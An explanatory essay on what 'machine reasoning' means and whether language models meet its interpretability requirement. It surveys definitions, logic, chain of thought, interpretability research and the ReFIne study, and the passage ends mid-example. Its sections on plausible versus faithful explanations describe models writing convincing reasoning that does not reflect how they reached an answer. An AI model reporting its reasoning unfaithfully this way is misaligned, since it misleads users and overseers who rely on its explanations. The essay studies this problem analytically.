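# Interpretable machine reasoning: what the term requires and whether language models meet it

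## What does "machine reasoning" mean?

Machine reasoning means drawing conclusions by machine from stored knowledge and observed facts, in a way that people can inspect. It is one of the oldest aims of artificial intelligence, and textbooks usually present it alongside machine learning. A typical product of machine learning is a mail filter that has learned to recognize spam by finding patterns in thousands of earlier messages. A program that calculates a person's tax is typical of machine reasoning, because it applies rules that somebody gave it from the tax code to a new case. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are harder to classify because developers train them on text, much as they would train any other learning system, yet the companies that sell them advertise their reasoning.

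Researchers disagree about whether the word "reasoning" applies to language models, partly because the word is unclear. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) argues that it does not apply and complains that the field's own definitions don't make clear what it means.

### The 2020 definition

*Machine Reasoning*, a tutorial by Microsoft researchers Duan, Tang and Zhou (2020) for the natural language processing conference EMNLP, defines the field by its aim. Research on machine reasoning aims to build interpretable AI systems that solve problems or draw conclusions under certain constraints, using the facts and observations they are given and existing knowledge, including models and common sense.

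Duan and colleagues concede that formal definitions vary between publications, so they add three features that reasoning systems usually share. The systems draw on a body of knowledge, which can be logical rules, common sense, passages of text or a knowledge graph (a network of entities joined by labelled relations, such as "Paris" and "France" joined by "is the capital of"). They apply an inference algorithm to that knowledge, and they make predictions that people can interpret. The tutorial sorts the systems into four families, ranging from purely symbolic programs to neural networks that gather outside evidence, and the three features are meant to apply to all of them.

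In 2020, the systems that led open benchmarks did not meet Duan and colleagues' definition of machine reasoning because they were not interpretable. They were large pre-trained black-box networks that gave no explicit evidence for their decisions. Duan and colleagues called this a dilemma of interpretability versus performance and expected it to pass. Under their definition, even a network that answers every question correctly is not reasoning if it offers no way to see how it reached its answers.

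The tutorial does not separately define the phrase "under certain constraints". One of the methods that Duan and colleagues review uses symbolic knowledge to constrain a neural network, which suggests that constraints are rules a conclusion may not break. These would include the laws of logic, the arithmetic of a problem, the clauses of a statute and the rules of a game.

### Rival definitions

The idea of combining what a machine is told with what it already knows goes back to the computer scientist John McCarthy, who presented his paper *Programs with Common Sense* at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958. He proposed that a program has common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough range of immediate consequences from those two sources. In a progress report from MIT, McCarthy and Minsky described his proposed system, the advice taker, as one that a person could instruct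 in declarative sentences as well as imperative ones. A command names the operation to carry out, whereas a declarative sentence such as "the car is at home" only states how things are, and the machine must work out what follows.

In McCarthy's example of a trip to the airport, the machine was to deduce the instruction to walk from the desk to the car. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel found this incredible, because calling a taxi might be cheaper and so the instruction could not follow from the premises. His objection holds for deduction in general, which can show that a plan would work but not that it is the one to choose, unless no other plan would work. The advice taker also worked on sentences, which leaves no obvious place for a system that learns from examples.

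*Learning to Reason* (Khardon and Roth, 1994) counts experience as a source of the knowledge used in reasoning. In its framework, a system acquires knowledge through the same interfaces to the world that learning theory assumes, and is judged by how well it then performs the reasoning task. The paper shows that combining learning and reasoning can succeed where treating them separately does not. One of its algorithms handles a class of propositional languages (logics that join whole statements with "and", "or" and "not") for which no efficient reasoning algorithm exists when the knowledge takes the traditional form of a list of formulas. Another handles a class that nobody knew how to learn in the traditional sense. Judging a system by its performance does not by itself require that a person be able to read what it has learned.

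*From Machine Learning to Machine Reasoning* (Bottou, 2011) defines reasoning much more widely, as "algebraically manipulating previously acquired knowledge in order to answer a new question". "Algebraically" here means that there are rules for combining pieces, as there are for adding and multiplying numbers. The pieces can be trained modules as well as sentences, and Bottou's example is face recognition. Photographs labelled with a person's name are scarce, but pairs of faces labelled "same person" or "different people" are easy to collect, since two faces in one picture usually belong to different people and two faces in successive frames of a video usually belong to the same one. An engineer uses these pairs to train a comparator together with a preprocessor, which turns an image into a compact code. The engineer then joins the preprocessor to a classifier and trains the combination on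 the few named portraits, so that what the preprocessor learned from comparing faces helps to identify them.

A program that reads printed pages also counts as reasoning, for the same reason. Engineers build it from a module that cuts the text into characters, another that recognises single characters, and a language model, each trained separately. Bottou's definition also covers logical and probabilistic inference, and he wanted to show a continuity between these and such pipelines. He argued that algebraic structures have mattered more in the history of mathematics than the objects they operate on, so it should make little difference whether the objects are premises or modules.

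This definition is so broad that it excludes very little. It does seem to exclude a single network that answers only the question engineers trained it on, since the network combines nothing and the question is not new. But Bottou counts mythology and astrology as reasoning systems, though he remarks that they are unlikely to have useful predictive capabilities. He also does not require interpretability, so the page reader could be entirely opaque and still qualify, whereas Duan and colleagues would exclude it.

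Huang and Chang (2022), in *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, define reasoning as logical and systematic thinking that uses "evidence and past experiences" to reach a conclusion or decision. Evidence corresponds roughly to what Duan and colleagues say a system is told. Past experience is more specific than "what it already knows", because it has to come from earlier cases rather than a rule book. Huang and Chang also distinguish formal reasoning, which follows set rules, from informal reasoning, which relies on intuition and common sense and is more adaptable but may be less reliable. They observe that papers on language models often mean informal reasoning without saying so. Like Bottou, they leave interpretability out of the definition. Defining reasoning as a kind of thinking is a problem when the subject is a machine, because "thinking" is also a contested word. They note in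 a footnote that their use of "reasoning" does not imply that language models truly reason.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

None of these definitions specifies how strongly the premises must support the conclusion. Logicians usually distinguish three patterns of reasoning, and a mechanic working out why a car will not start may use all of them.

The mechanic knows that no car starts with an empty fuel tank, and sees that this tank is empty. It follows that this car will not start. That is deduction: if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true too. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025), a survey of reasoning in language models, *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) states

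 the condition for a chain of several steps. Write x for the input and r₁, r₂ and so on for the steps. The chain is deductive if x ∪ {r₁, …, rₖ₋₁} ⊨ rₖ for every step k, and if the input and the steps together entail the answer. The sign ⊨ stands for entailment: the conclusion holds in every possible situation in which the premises hold. A single step that fails this test spoils the chain, however good the others are.

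Suppose next that most cars of one make that came in last winter had weak batteries. The mechanic concludes that batteries in cars of that make do badly in the cold. This is induction, a step from observed cases to a rule that probably covers new ones. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* gives a formal version that includes a measure of each candidate rule's complexity. Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of cases, so some such measure is necessary to choose among them.

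Abduction picks the most plausible explanation of what someone has observed, given background knowledge. Suppose the car in the workshop only clicks when the driver turns the key, and its headlamps are dim. The mechanic settles on a weak battery because it would explain both facts, while an empty tank would explain neither. In Huang and Chang's example, a car will not start and there is a puddle under the engine, so the most likely explanation is a leaking radiator. Their example shows how easily abduction goes wrong, since a leak explains the puddle better than it explains why the car will not start.

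The philosopher Charles Peirce treated abduction, deduction and induction as stages of one inquiry, and *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025), a survey of how language models discover hypotheses, adopts his scheme. The mechanic forms the hypothesis of a weak battery by abduction, deduces that the engine should start with a fresh one, and fits one to test the hypothesis. Peirce called this last stage induction, whereas most textbooks use the word for generalising from cases. The line between induction and abduction is also unclear. *Logical Reasoning over Natural Language as Knowledge Representation* (2023) reports a proposal to distinguish them by generality, though they still overlap under it. Both give explanations, but an abductive one concerns a single case, such as "this battery is weak", while an inductive one concerns many, such as "these batteries fail in the cold".

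Deduction has a stricter vocabulary. An argument is valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not these are true. It is sound when it is valid and its premises are true as well. Take a hasty mechanic who argues as follows:

- Every car that will not start has a flat battery.
- This car will not start.
- Therefore this car has a flat battery.

The argument is valid but unsound, because an empty tank will also stop a car. If the battery is in fact flat, the mechanic has reached a true conclusion by an unsound argument. Suppose a colleague replaces the false premise with a true one, that a car with a flat battery will not start. The premises and conclusion are now all true, but the argument is invalid, since the car might have failed for some other reason. Anyone who checked only the diagnosis would pass both mechanics. The colleague's argument might still be good abduction,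 meaning a reasonable guess at the cause, and it fails only if it is offered as proof.

### Language models and chains of thought

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. One forward pass, a single run through the model's layers, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. The software selects a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so "the cat" can become "the cat sat" and eventually a full sentence. The model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, store what it has learned, and the user supplies further information in the prompt.

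Early users asked language models for an answer and got one straight away. As Huang and Chang recount, in 2022 Wei and colleagues included a few examples in the prompt with the working written out. In one of them, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The example states that two cans of three make six and that 5 + 6 = 11 before giving the answer, 11. Given a new question after such examples, a large model writes out similar working, and its accuracy on arithmetic, symbolic and commonsense problems rises, sometimes strikingly. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. Kojima and colleagues found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could elicit it without any examples. Developers have since built this behavior into models by training them on many samples of worked reasoning, then using reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, to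 encourage long chains of thought before the answer. Companies sell the resulting systems as reasoning models.

Text of this kind can follow any of the three patterns. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* treats a model's ability to pick up a rule from a few examples in the prompt as induction, and its ability to generate explanations for an observation as abduction. The abduction label fits only loosely, because the formal definition requires the most plausible of the candidate hypotheses, while a model that samples from a probability distribution produces a plausible one that may not be the best.

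### Reasoning as search

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of reasoning for testing language models. It defines reasoning as a search for intermediate concepts that connect the concepts in a question to those in an answer. The paper finds a precedent in John Locke, who described the mind as searching through intervening ideas when it cannot compare two ideas directly.

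Formally, the system starts from an input x and passes through a series of states, s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on, choosing each operation fₜ based on the previous state. It stops at the first step k for which a test H(x, sₖ) returns 1, which means that it has reached the goal. Taking many steps is not enough to count as reasoning in the sense of Nwadike and colleagues, because both the next step and the stopping point must depend on what the system has found so far. A mechanic who works through the same twenty-point checklist on every car takes many steps without searching for anything, so this does not count. It would count if the mechanic measured the battery, found it healthy, checked the fuel line because of that reading, and stopped on finding the blockage.

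A language model's forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers, so it cannot run longer when a question is harder. A chain of thought removes that limit, at least in principle, because the model can write down a partial result, read it back as part of the text, and continue for as many tokens as the problem requires.

Nwadike and colleagues distinguish reasoning from two other ways to reach a correct answer, and illustrate each with an item from a published test.

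Memorisation means reproducing, almost exactly, a sequence of tokens that the system has seen before. One question in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", a term that neither a machine nor a person could derive from the question without having seen or heard it before.

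Comprehension, in their usage, is the ability to answer from learned associations that still hold when the wording changes. In one item from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Sammy wanted to go to where the people were. The options for where he might go include a race track, the desert, an apartment, a roadblock and "populated areas". The association between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to pick the right answer without a chain of steps.

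For reasoning, they use LogiQA, a test of logical puzzles. In one puzzle, a research report finds that a special education programme improves the later school success of the children aged three to five whom it studied, and concludes that a similar programme for all children would improve theirs. The solver must choose the option that exposes the gap in this argument. The correct option is that the investigators had unknowingly included many children who had already received some other education. That education might account for the children's success, which would leave the conclusion without support. The other options are that children's abilities change at this age, that a national programme would cost public money, and that some parents wrongly believe early schooling takes up time for independent exploration. None of these affects the inference. To solve the puzzle, a solver has to work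 out what the argument assumes and then check each option against that assumption.

The categories describe how a system arrives at an answer, so the same item can belong to different categories for different systems. Nwadike and colleagues say that a system could not answer the LogiQA item by memorisation or comprehension alone, but a model that had met the item and its answer in training could repeat the letter. They make a similar point about school mathematics, where a model that has seen three problems of one type may have to reason through the fourth, while a model that has seen ten thousand may complete the next by something like muscle memory. The LogiQA item is also an imperfect illustration of search, since a solver could run through its four options in a fixed order every time.

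Their definition is narrower than the 2020 one in that it excludes a system that always takes the same number of steps, which Duan and colleagues would include. It is looser in that a search can stop confidently at a false conclusion and still be a search. Nwadike and colleagues therefore assess the quality of the steps separately, and they call a chain valid when its steps are correct by the rules of the subject and consistent with one another. This is stricter than logical validity in one respect, because a step that states a false fact would fail their test, while logical validity does not require true premises.

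### Must a reasoner see why the conclusion follows?

Some philosophers would say that all of this misses what matters most in inference. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, discusses a person who wakes up, recalls that it rained last night, knows that the streets are wet if it rained, and concludes that the streets are wet. He argues that what he calls the taking condition separates this inference from a mere succession of thoughts. The condition requires people who infer to take their premises to support the conclusion, and to draw the conclusion for that reason.

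In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) argues that the content of one thought can trigger another without the thinker making an inference. His example is a gloomy man who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, at once thinks of how much suffering there is in the world. This is more than a blind reflex because it depends on what the first thought is about, but the man has not inferred the suffering from the fun, and nobody would accuse him of inferring it badly. For Boghossian, inference in the sense that matters to the theory of knowledge establishes the premises as the thinker's reasons, allows the new belief to be assessed as well or badly supported, and makes the thinker responsible for reasoning well or badly. He argues that machines do not meet the responsibility condition, because people may blame a machine's designers, builders or users but do not blame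 the machine. He accepts that transitions which depend on content may well account for what people are tempted to call inference in machines, but denies that they are inference in this sense.

McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, reply that people can infer without taking their premises to support their conclusion. Someone who thinks that the keys are in the bag or the jacket, and that they are not in the jacket, concludes that they are in the bag. If inference required a belief that the premises support the conclusion, every reasoner would need a concept of support. Young children and animals seem to reason, but they probably have no such concept. There is also a regress if that belief acts as an extra premise, because the reasoner then needs a further belief that the enlarged set of premises supports the conclusion, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll published a version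 of this puzzle in 1895.

Boghossian later answered that the taking state resembles a belief but that, in the basic cases, a thinker can enter it only through an intuition, without inference. The state can then guide thought directly, just as a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand whenever the ball comes to the left can do so without inferring anything before each stroke. McHugh and Way had already considered the related proposal that the taking is itself an intuition. They granted that this helps to explain how the taking could be rational, but they could not see how an intuition would get anyone to draw the conclusion unless it too supplied a premise. They also explain more simply what is wrong with an invalid inference whose premises and conclusion happen to be true. Inference, they say, is an attempt to get from truths to truths, and this one used a route that does not reliably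 do so. Wright (2012) and Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, also reject the taking condition.

Boghossian has to answer these objections, though the gloomy man remains a difficult case for anyone who thinks that a causal link between thoughts is enough for reasoning. Engineers do not have to wait for this dispute to be settled. McHugh and Way distinguish between taking premises to support a conclusion, which is a state of mind, and treating them as support, which shows in what a reasoner does. A behavioural definition requires only the second. An experimenter can change a premise and check whether the conclusion changes as it should, or reword the premise without changing its meaning and check whether the conclusion stays the same. Neither test depends on whether the machine has an attitude towards its premises. However, a system whose associations always happened to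 match good inferences would pass, and the definition does not settle who should be held responsible for a bad conclusion.

### What a language model would have to do

A language model reasons in the sense of the 2020 definition only if it has stored facts or rules before a question arrives and can use them to answer questions that do not mention them. These facts and rules are in the model's weights, where nobody can look up a rule as they could in McCarthy's list of sentences.

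Machine reasoning must also take account of observed facts, meaning the particulars in a prompt or retrieved document, even when they contradict expectations. A mechanic who knows that a certain make of battery usually fails in winter should still trust a meter reading that shows one is healthy.

Khardon and Roth, like Huang and Chang, include experience in their accounts of reasoning. A system should draw better conclusions after seeing earlier cases or failing at its own attempts. Experience is hard to separate from stored knowledge in a model that acquired that knowledge by training on examples, so the clearest evidence that it uses experience would be a change in performance after new cases.

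The inference has to meet a standard that depends on its type. If the conclusion is supposed to follow necessarily from the premises, every step should be valid, and the argument is sound only if the premises are also true. If the inference is a generalisation or a proposed explanation, it should be judged by how well the evidence supports the conclusion, and a likely guess should not be presented as a proof.

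The rival definitions differ most from that of Duan and colleagues on interpretability, the requirement that a person be able to understand how the system reached its conclusion. A system can meet this requirement in more than one way. Anyone can read a chain of thought, but it may not meet the requirement, because the text may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

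## What makes a reasoning system interpretable?

A definition that requires machine reasoning to be interpretable is only as clear as the word "interpretable", which researchers have used for quite different properties. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that machine learning papers often called their models interpretable without defining the term. He also found that people wanted interpretability for different reasons. Some wanted grounds for trusting a model, some hoped to learn about causes, and others wanted to check whether a decision was fair.

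These people all worry that the usual test of a model, how often its predictions match the right answers, leaves out something important. Lipton cites a model described by Caruana and colleagues that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for others. The prediction fitted the records because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given these patients less care, and it could not have detected the danger from the model's accuracy on past records.

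Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that people need explanations when nobody has fully specified what a system should achieve. They think some systems, such as machines that sort letters by postal code, don't need explanations, because either mistakes have no serious consequences or engineers have already tested the system thoroughly in use.

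### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton divides the meanings of "interpretable" into two groups. Transparency means that a person can understand how the model works. Post-hoc explanation means giving people useful information about a model or its decisions afterwards, often without showing how it works.

Transparency can apply to a whole model, to its parts or to its training. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from its input and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree covers "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, mathematicians can prove that training arrives at a single solution,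 but they cannot prove this for deep neural networks.

A part of a model that looks meaningful can still mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model may link vaccination to a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who read only the weight on vaccination could draw the wrong conclusion.

Post-hoc explanations include written justifications, heat maps of the parts of an image that most affected the output, and lists of similar cases, such as earlier tumours that resemble one a model has classified as malignant. People also explain themselves this way. Nobody can follow the calculations in a human brain, and people may make a decision by one process and explain it by another. So if human reasoners count as interpretable, it is in the post-hoc sense.

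A chain of thought may be part of the mechanism, but it does not show what happens inside each forward pass, so it does not fit neatly into either group.

### Testing explanations on people

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. They observe that most research relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and propose using experiments instead.

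The most convincing experiment uses the real task. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with the help of a system's explanations while researchers record whether the doctors catch more errors, and whether explanations written by other people help them as much. A cheaper experiment gives volunteers a simplified task. They might see an input and an explanation, then predict the system's output, even if that output is wrong, or say how the input would have to change to produce a different one. Researchers can also ask them which of two explanations is better. The cheapest method involves no people and measures a proxy, such as the number of rules in a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this method is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy.

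Asking readers to predict a system's output is a harder test of an explanation than asking which explanation they prefer, because readers can like an explanation and still be unable to predict what the system will do next. But even perfect predictions would not prove that the explanation describes the system's own calculation, since different calculations can give the same results.

### Models that are interpretable by design

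Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses this gap to argue that people should not rely on explanations of black boxes when a decision matters. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. The usual explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, but one that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about it in a tenth of cases, and the user cannot tell which.

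Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use in parole and bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model that approximated its scores, found that the approximation depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so the approximation could have used race where COMPAS used those two factors. Her argument leaves open whether COMPAS depends on race, and shows only that the approximation could not settle the question.

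Rudin favors models that people can read directly. The CORELS algorithm produced three if-then rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, that predict re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of entries and the errors are independent, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

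She also rejects the idea that greater accuracy requires less interpretability, the dilemma that Duan and colleagues described in 2020. She finds that complex models often do no better than simple ones when data come in tables with meaningful columns. In her work on power failures in New York City, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Performance improved significantly when her team read the results and reprocessed the data, because they could correct the records and discard false assumptions.

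Lipton had already argued that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, since an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) similarly warns against assuming that a model is interpretable because of its type. Rudin accepts that no single definition of interpretability suits every field, and Lipton's objection does not affect her three-rule list, but it does limit her recommendation to tasks that a small model can do well. Her best evidence comes from records such as criminal histories, and nobody has found a short list of rules that answers open-ended questions in ordinary language.

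### Plausible and faithful explanations

Researchers who study language models, such as Jacovi and Goldberg, distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, point out that language models write well enough to give highly plausible explanations that aren't faithful. They cite Agarwal and colleagues' argument that faithfulness is critical in work such as medical diagnosis, whereas plausibility matters more in storytelling and teaching.

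Human approval of an explanation measures only its plausibility because the people judging it cannot see the model's computation. They see a question, an answer and an explanation, and they compare the explanation with how they would solve the problem themselves. If the model used a different method, they cannot tell. They can even favour a false explanation, since an invented account of a sensible method will probably convince more people than an accurate account of a bizarre one.

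This becomes a practical problem when developers train a system to produce explanations that people like. Lipton describes work by Krening and colleagues in which one model chose actions in a game and another explained its strategy. They trained the second model to imitate explanations from human players, so it could sound like a good player without describing what the first model did. Lipton adds that people also give misleading explanations, as when admissions officers cite "leadership" or "originality" for decisions that reflect racial or gender discrimination.

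In an example from Rudin, a heat map showed which parts of a photograph a neural network had used as evidence for the label "Siberian husky", and the map for "transverse flute" looked almost the same. A viewer who saw only the husky map might well have thought it explained the label. To test whether an explanation is faithful, an experimenter has to intervene, for instance by changing something the explanation cites and checking whether the answer changes. Researchers have done this with chains of thought.

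### Attributive, contrastive and actionable explanations

*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) classifies explanations by the questions they answer. The team works at the telecoms company Ericsson, and its running example is a network that must deliver data within 25 milliseconds. One program predicts that delays will soon exceed the limit, and others find the cause, look for a new route and plan the change.

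An attributive explanation shows why the system reached its conclusion. Suppose the program that looks for causes concludes that a router port is congested. Write KB for its knowledge base of rules and facts, i for the observation that the network is losing more data packets than usual, and o for the conclusion. Then KB ∪ {i} ⊢ o, which means that the program can derive o from KB and i together. The explanation is a part of the knowledge base, KB′, that is enough to derive o from i and contains nothing unnecessary. An engineer can then read a few rules instead of the whole knowledge base.

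A contrastive explanation shows why the system gave one result rather than another. If the planning program proposes sending data through a particular data centre and an engineer asks why, the program can produce an alternative plan that avoids that centre and show that the alternative does worse on a measure the engineer cares about, such as delay.

An actionable explanation identifies what people can change to get the result they want. Suppose no route through a network satisfies all of an operator's constraints. Some constraints, B, are compulsory, including the limit on delay. Others, H, are preferences, such as a cap on hops between devices. The explanation is a minimal set of preferences, C, that the operator can give up to make a route possible, so that B ∪ (H ∖ C) is consistent. Here the advice might be to allow more hops.

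Čyras and colleagues found attributive explanations throughout the field, but few actionable ones. They also deny that a modern reasoning system is explainable merely because it manipulates symbols. Symbols do make explanations easier to check, though, because anyone with access to the knowledge base can confirm that KB′ belongs to it and yields the conclusion. A language model can write all three types of explanation on request, but its readers have no list of rules to check them against.

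### Three explanations of a refused loan

An explanation can be legible, faithful or valid without having the other two properties, and a refused loan shows how they come apart. Suppose that Maria applies for a loan. Her debts amount to 45% of her income, her bank accounts are on average fourteen months old, and the lender's program turns her down. The lender writes to her:

> We refused your application because your debts are 45% of your income. We refuse everyone whose debts are above 40%.

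Anyone can understand this letter, and the refusal follows from what it states. But if the program never used Maria's debts and refused her because her accounts are new, the explanation is legible and valid but unfaithful. She could pay off everything she owes, apply again and still be refused.

An accurate report of what the program did might read as follows:

> Everyone who defaulted last year had accounts less than two years old. Your accounts are less than two years old. Therefore you will default, and we refuse your application.

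This is faithful and easy to follow, but invalid. Even if every defaulter had new accounts, most people with new accounts may have repaid their loans. The mechanic who inferred a flat battery from a car that would not start made the same mistake. The report is still more useful to Maria than the letter about her debts because she can see the error and challenge it. Lipton argues that an explanation helps people contest a decision only if it makes claims that could be false and gives them a way to have the decision changed if those claims are false.

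Now suppose that another lender refuses the same application, using a scorecard with 4,000 rules. Each rule adds or subtracts points, and the lender refuses anyone who ends up with fewer than 620. Its explanation lists every rule in order:

> Rule 1: no late payments in the past year, add 12 points. Total: 512. Rule 2: average account age below 18 months, subtract 9 points. Total: 503.

After 3,998 more entries, the total is 612. The list is faithful because it is the calculation itself, and valid because each total follows from the one before and the refusal follows from the last total. Each entry is clear, so the scorecard is also decomposable. But hardly anyone could keep the whole list in mind or say which rules made the difference. Maria would need a summary, and whoever wrote it would have to choose which rules to mention, so the summary might not be faithful. The calculation could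 also be valid without being sound, for example if the lender had recorded someone else's debts as hers.

Some studies of language models confuse faithfulness with correctness. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Xu and colleagues that labelled a response unfaithful when its answer was right but its reasoning was wrong. But faithful reasoning can be wrong, as it is in the argument about Maria's accounts, and a model can also give correct reasoning that it didn't use to reach its answer.

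### Training a model to explain itself

In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) tried to train reasoning models for several of these properties at once. They wanted the reasoning text to be interpretable, by which they mean clear and well organised, so their "interpretability" is closer to legibility. They also wanted the text to be faithful, stating everything that influenced the answer, and the model to be reliable, assessing its own work and realistically estimating how likely its answer was to be correct.

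Sun and colleagues started with Qwen3, a family of open language models, in versions with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The 8-billion version wrote solutions to 10,000 mathematics problems in a fixed format. It restated each problem, listed the facts, made a plan, worked through the solution while referring back to those sections, gave an answer, and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers discarded the solutions with wrong answers and trained all three versions on the remaining 8,000 or so.

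They then used reinforcement learning on 2,000 problems, many of which the 8-billion model had previously failed. The models wrote four solutions to each problem, and four equally weighted components determined the reward:

- whether the final answer was correct;
- whether every section appeared once and in the right order;
- whether the working contained the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan", the names of the earlier sections;
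- how well the stated confidence matched the result.

The confidence score was 1 − (p − y)², where p is the model's stated confidence from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that rates its confidence at 9 out of 10 scores 0.99 if it is right and 0.19 if it is wrong. It gets the highest average score by stating its true chance of being right.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues trained "plain" models on the same amount of data without the special format, and rewarded them only for correct answers. They report that ReFIne improved interpretability by 44.0%, faithfulness by 18.8% and reliability by 42.4%.

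The improvement in interpretability looks much smaller when people are the judges. QwQ-32B, another language model, strongly preferred ReFIne's texts, but human raters who compared the 8-billion-parameter models on 80 problems preferred ReFIne 52.4% of the time and the plain model 46.7%. With only about 240 judgments, that gap could easily be chance. The difference was clearer among strong preferences, with raters calling ReFIne clearly better in 26.4% of all judgments and the plain model clearly better in 10.1%.

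To measure faithfulness, Sun and colleagues added a hint to each question saying that an authoritative professor had indicated the correct answer. They then counted how often a model's text mentioned the hint when the model had been wrong without it and right with it. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the 8-billion-parameter ReFIne model mentioned the hint in 95.7% of these cases and the plain model in 66.0%. The difference was smaller on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the rates were 85.6% and 81.7%. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the ReFIne format, which requires the model to list the facts it has received. The test shows that ReFIne models disclose one kind of influence more often, but not whether they would disclose an influence that does not appear in the prompt.

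Another experiment tested whether the answer depended on the written preparation. The researchers took problems that a model had solved, multiplied the numbers in its restatement, facts and plan by random factors between two and five, and let it continue. The smallest model got up to half of the problems wrong. The 8-billion-parameter model got between 4.4% and 18.8% wrong, depending on the test, because it often detected that the numbers did not match the original question. So the text influences the answer, but a stronger model can recover from errors in it. Sun and colleagues say that whether the text reflects the model's internal computation remains an open problem.

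ReFIne's confidence ratings were better than the plain models' in most comparisons. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the average gap between the 8-billion-parameter model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 3.2 percentage points, against 10.5 for the plain model. But the ratings were not very sensitive to the quality of the reasoning. When the researchers randomly replaced words and numbers in the model's AIME solutions but kept the final answers, its average confidence fell only from 8.6 to 8.2.

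ReFIne also made the models less accurate on the hardest mathematics. On the 2025 AIME problems, the 8-billion-parameter ReFIne model solved 56.7%, while the plain model solved 68.3%. None of the four rewards depended on whether the individual steps were valid, so a model could receive the full reward for a well-organised solution that reached the right answer by a faulty argument.

### Interpretable to whom?

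The 2020 definition does not specify who must be able to interpret a system, or in how much detail. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) asks who will find explanations accessible, comprehensible and useful. Čyras and colleagues adopt a definition of explainable AI that begins "Given an audience", though they think the purpose of an explanation matters more than who receives it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest several ways readers may differ that experimenters could test. One is how much time they have, since a nurse at a bedside may have seconds to understand an explanation, while a scientist may have days. Another is expertise, which affects the units in which a person takes in information, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call cognitive chunks. A clinician may group autism and ADHD as developmental conditions, while another reader would see two separate facts. An expert may also prefer a larger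 model that confirms what they already know over a smaller but more opaque one. Finally, readers may differ in whether they want to understand a single decision or the system's behaviour in general.

Maria needs to know why the lender refused her and what she could change. A regulator checking for discrimination needs to know how the scorecard treats thousands of applicants, which no explanation of Maria's case could show. The engineer who maintains the scorecard may need all 4,000 rules and has the time and tools to search them, so the list is interpretable to the engineer even though it is useless to Maria.

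Attribution graphs, which map how features inside a language model influence one another and its output, may help a specialist but mean nothing to most users. A formal proof can be too long for any mathematician to follow as a whole, even though a computer can verify every step. Lipton advises anyone who calls a system interpretable to say which meaning they intend and, if they offer post-hoc explanations, to state what the explanations are for and provide evidence that they serve that purpose.

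## How did earlier systems combine stored knowledge with observed facts?

Before language models, engineers building a reasoning system had to decide how to store its knowledge, how to give it the facts of a new case, and how it would draw a conclusion from both. Duan and colleagues sort these systems into four families: symbolic, probabilistic, neural-symbolic and neural-evidence. Case-based reasoning is not one of the four, although it depends most directly on experience because it works from stored past cases.

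### Rules and an inference engine

A symbolic system stores its knowledge as explicit statements, usually if-then rules. One example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating blood infections and meningitis. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes its two main parts: a knowledge base, which held facts and rules about infections, and an inference engine, which applied them. Doctors supplied the facts of each case by answering questions at a terminal.

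Other symbolic systems similarly separate general knowledge from particular facts. An ontology, which is a formal description of the concepts in a field, has a TBox of general laws and an ABox of facts about individual things (Ghidalia, Bertaux and colleagues, 2024, *Combining Machine Learning and Ontology*).

An inference engine can apply rules in two directions. Suppose that a garage has a program with these rules:

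- If the headlamps are dim, the battery is weak.
- If the battery is weak, the car needs charging.

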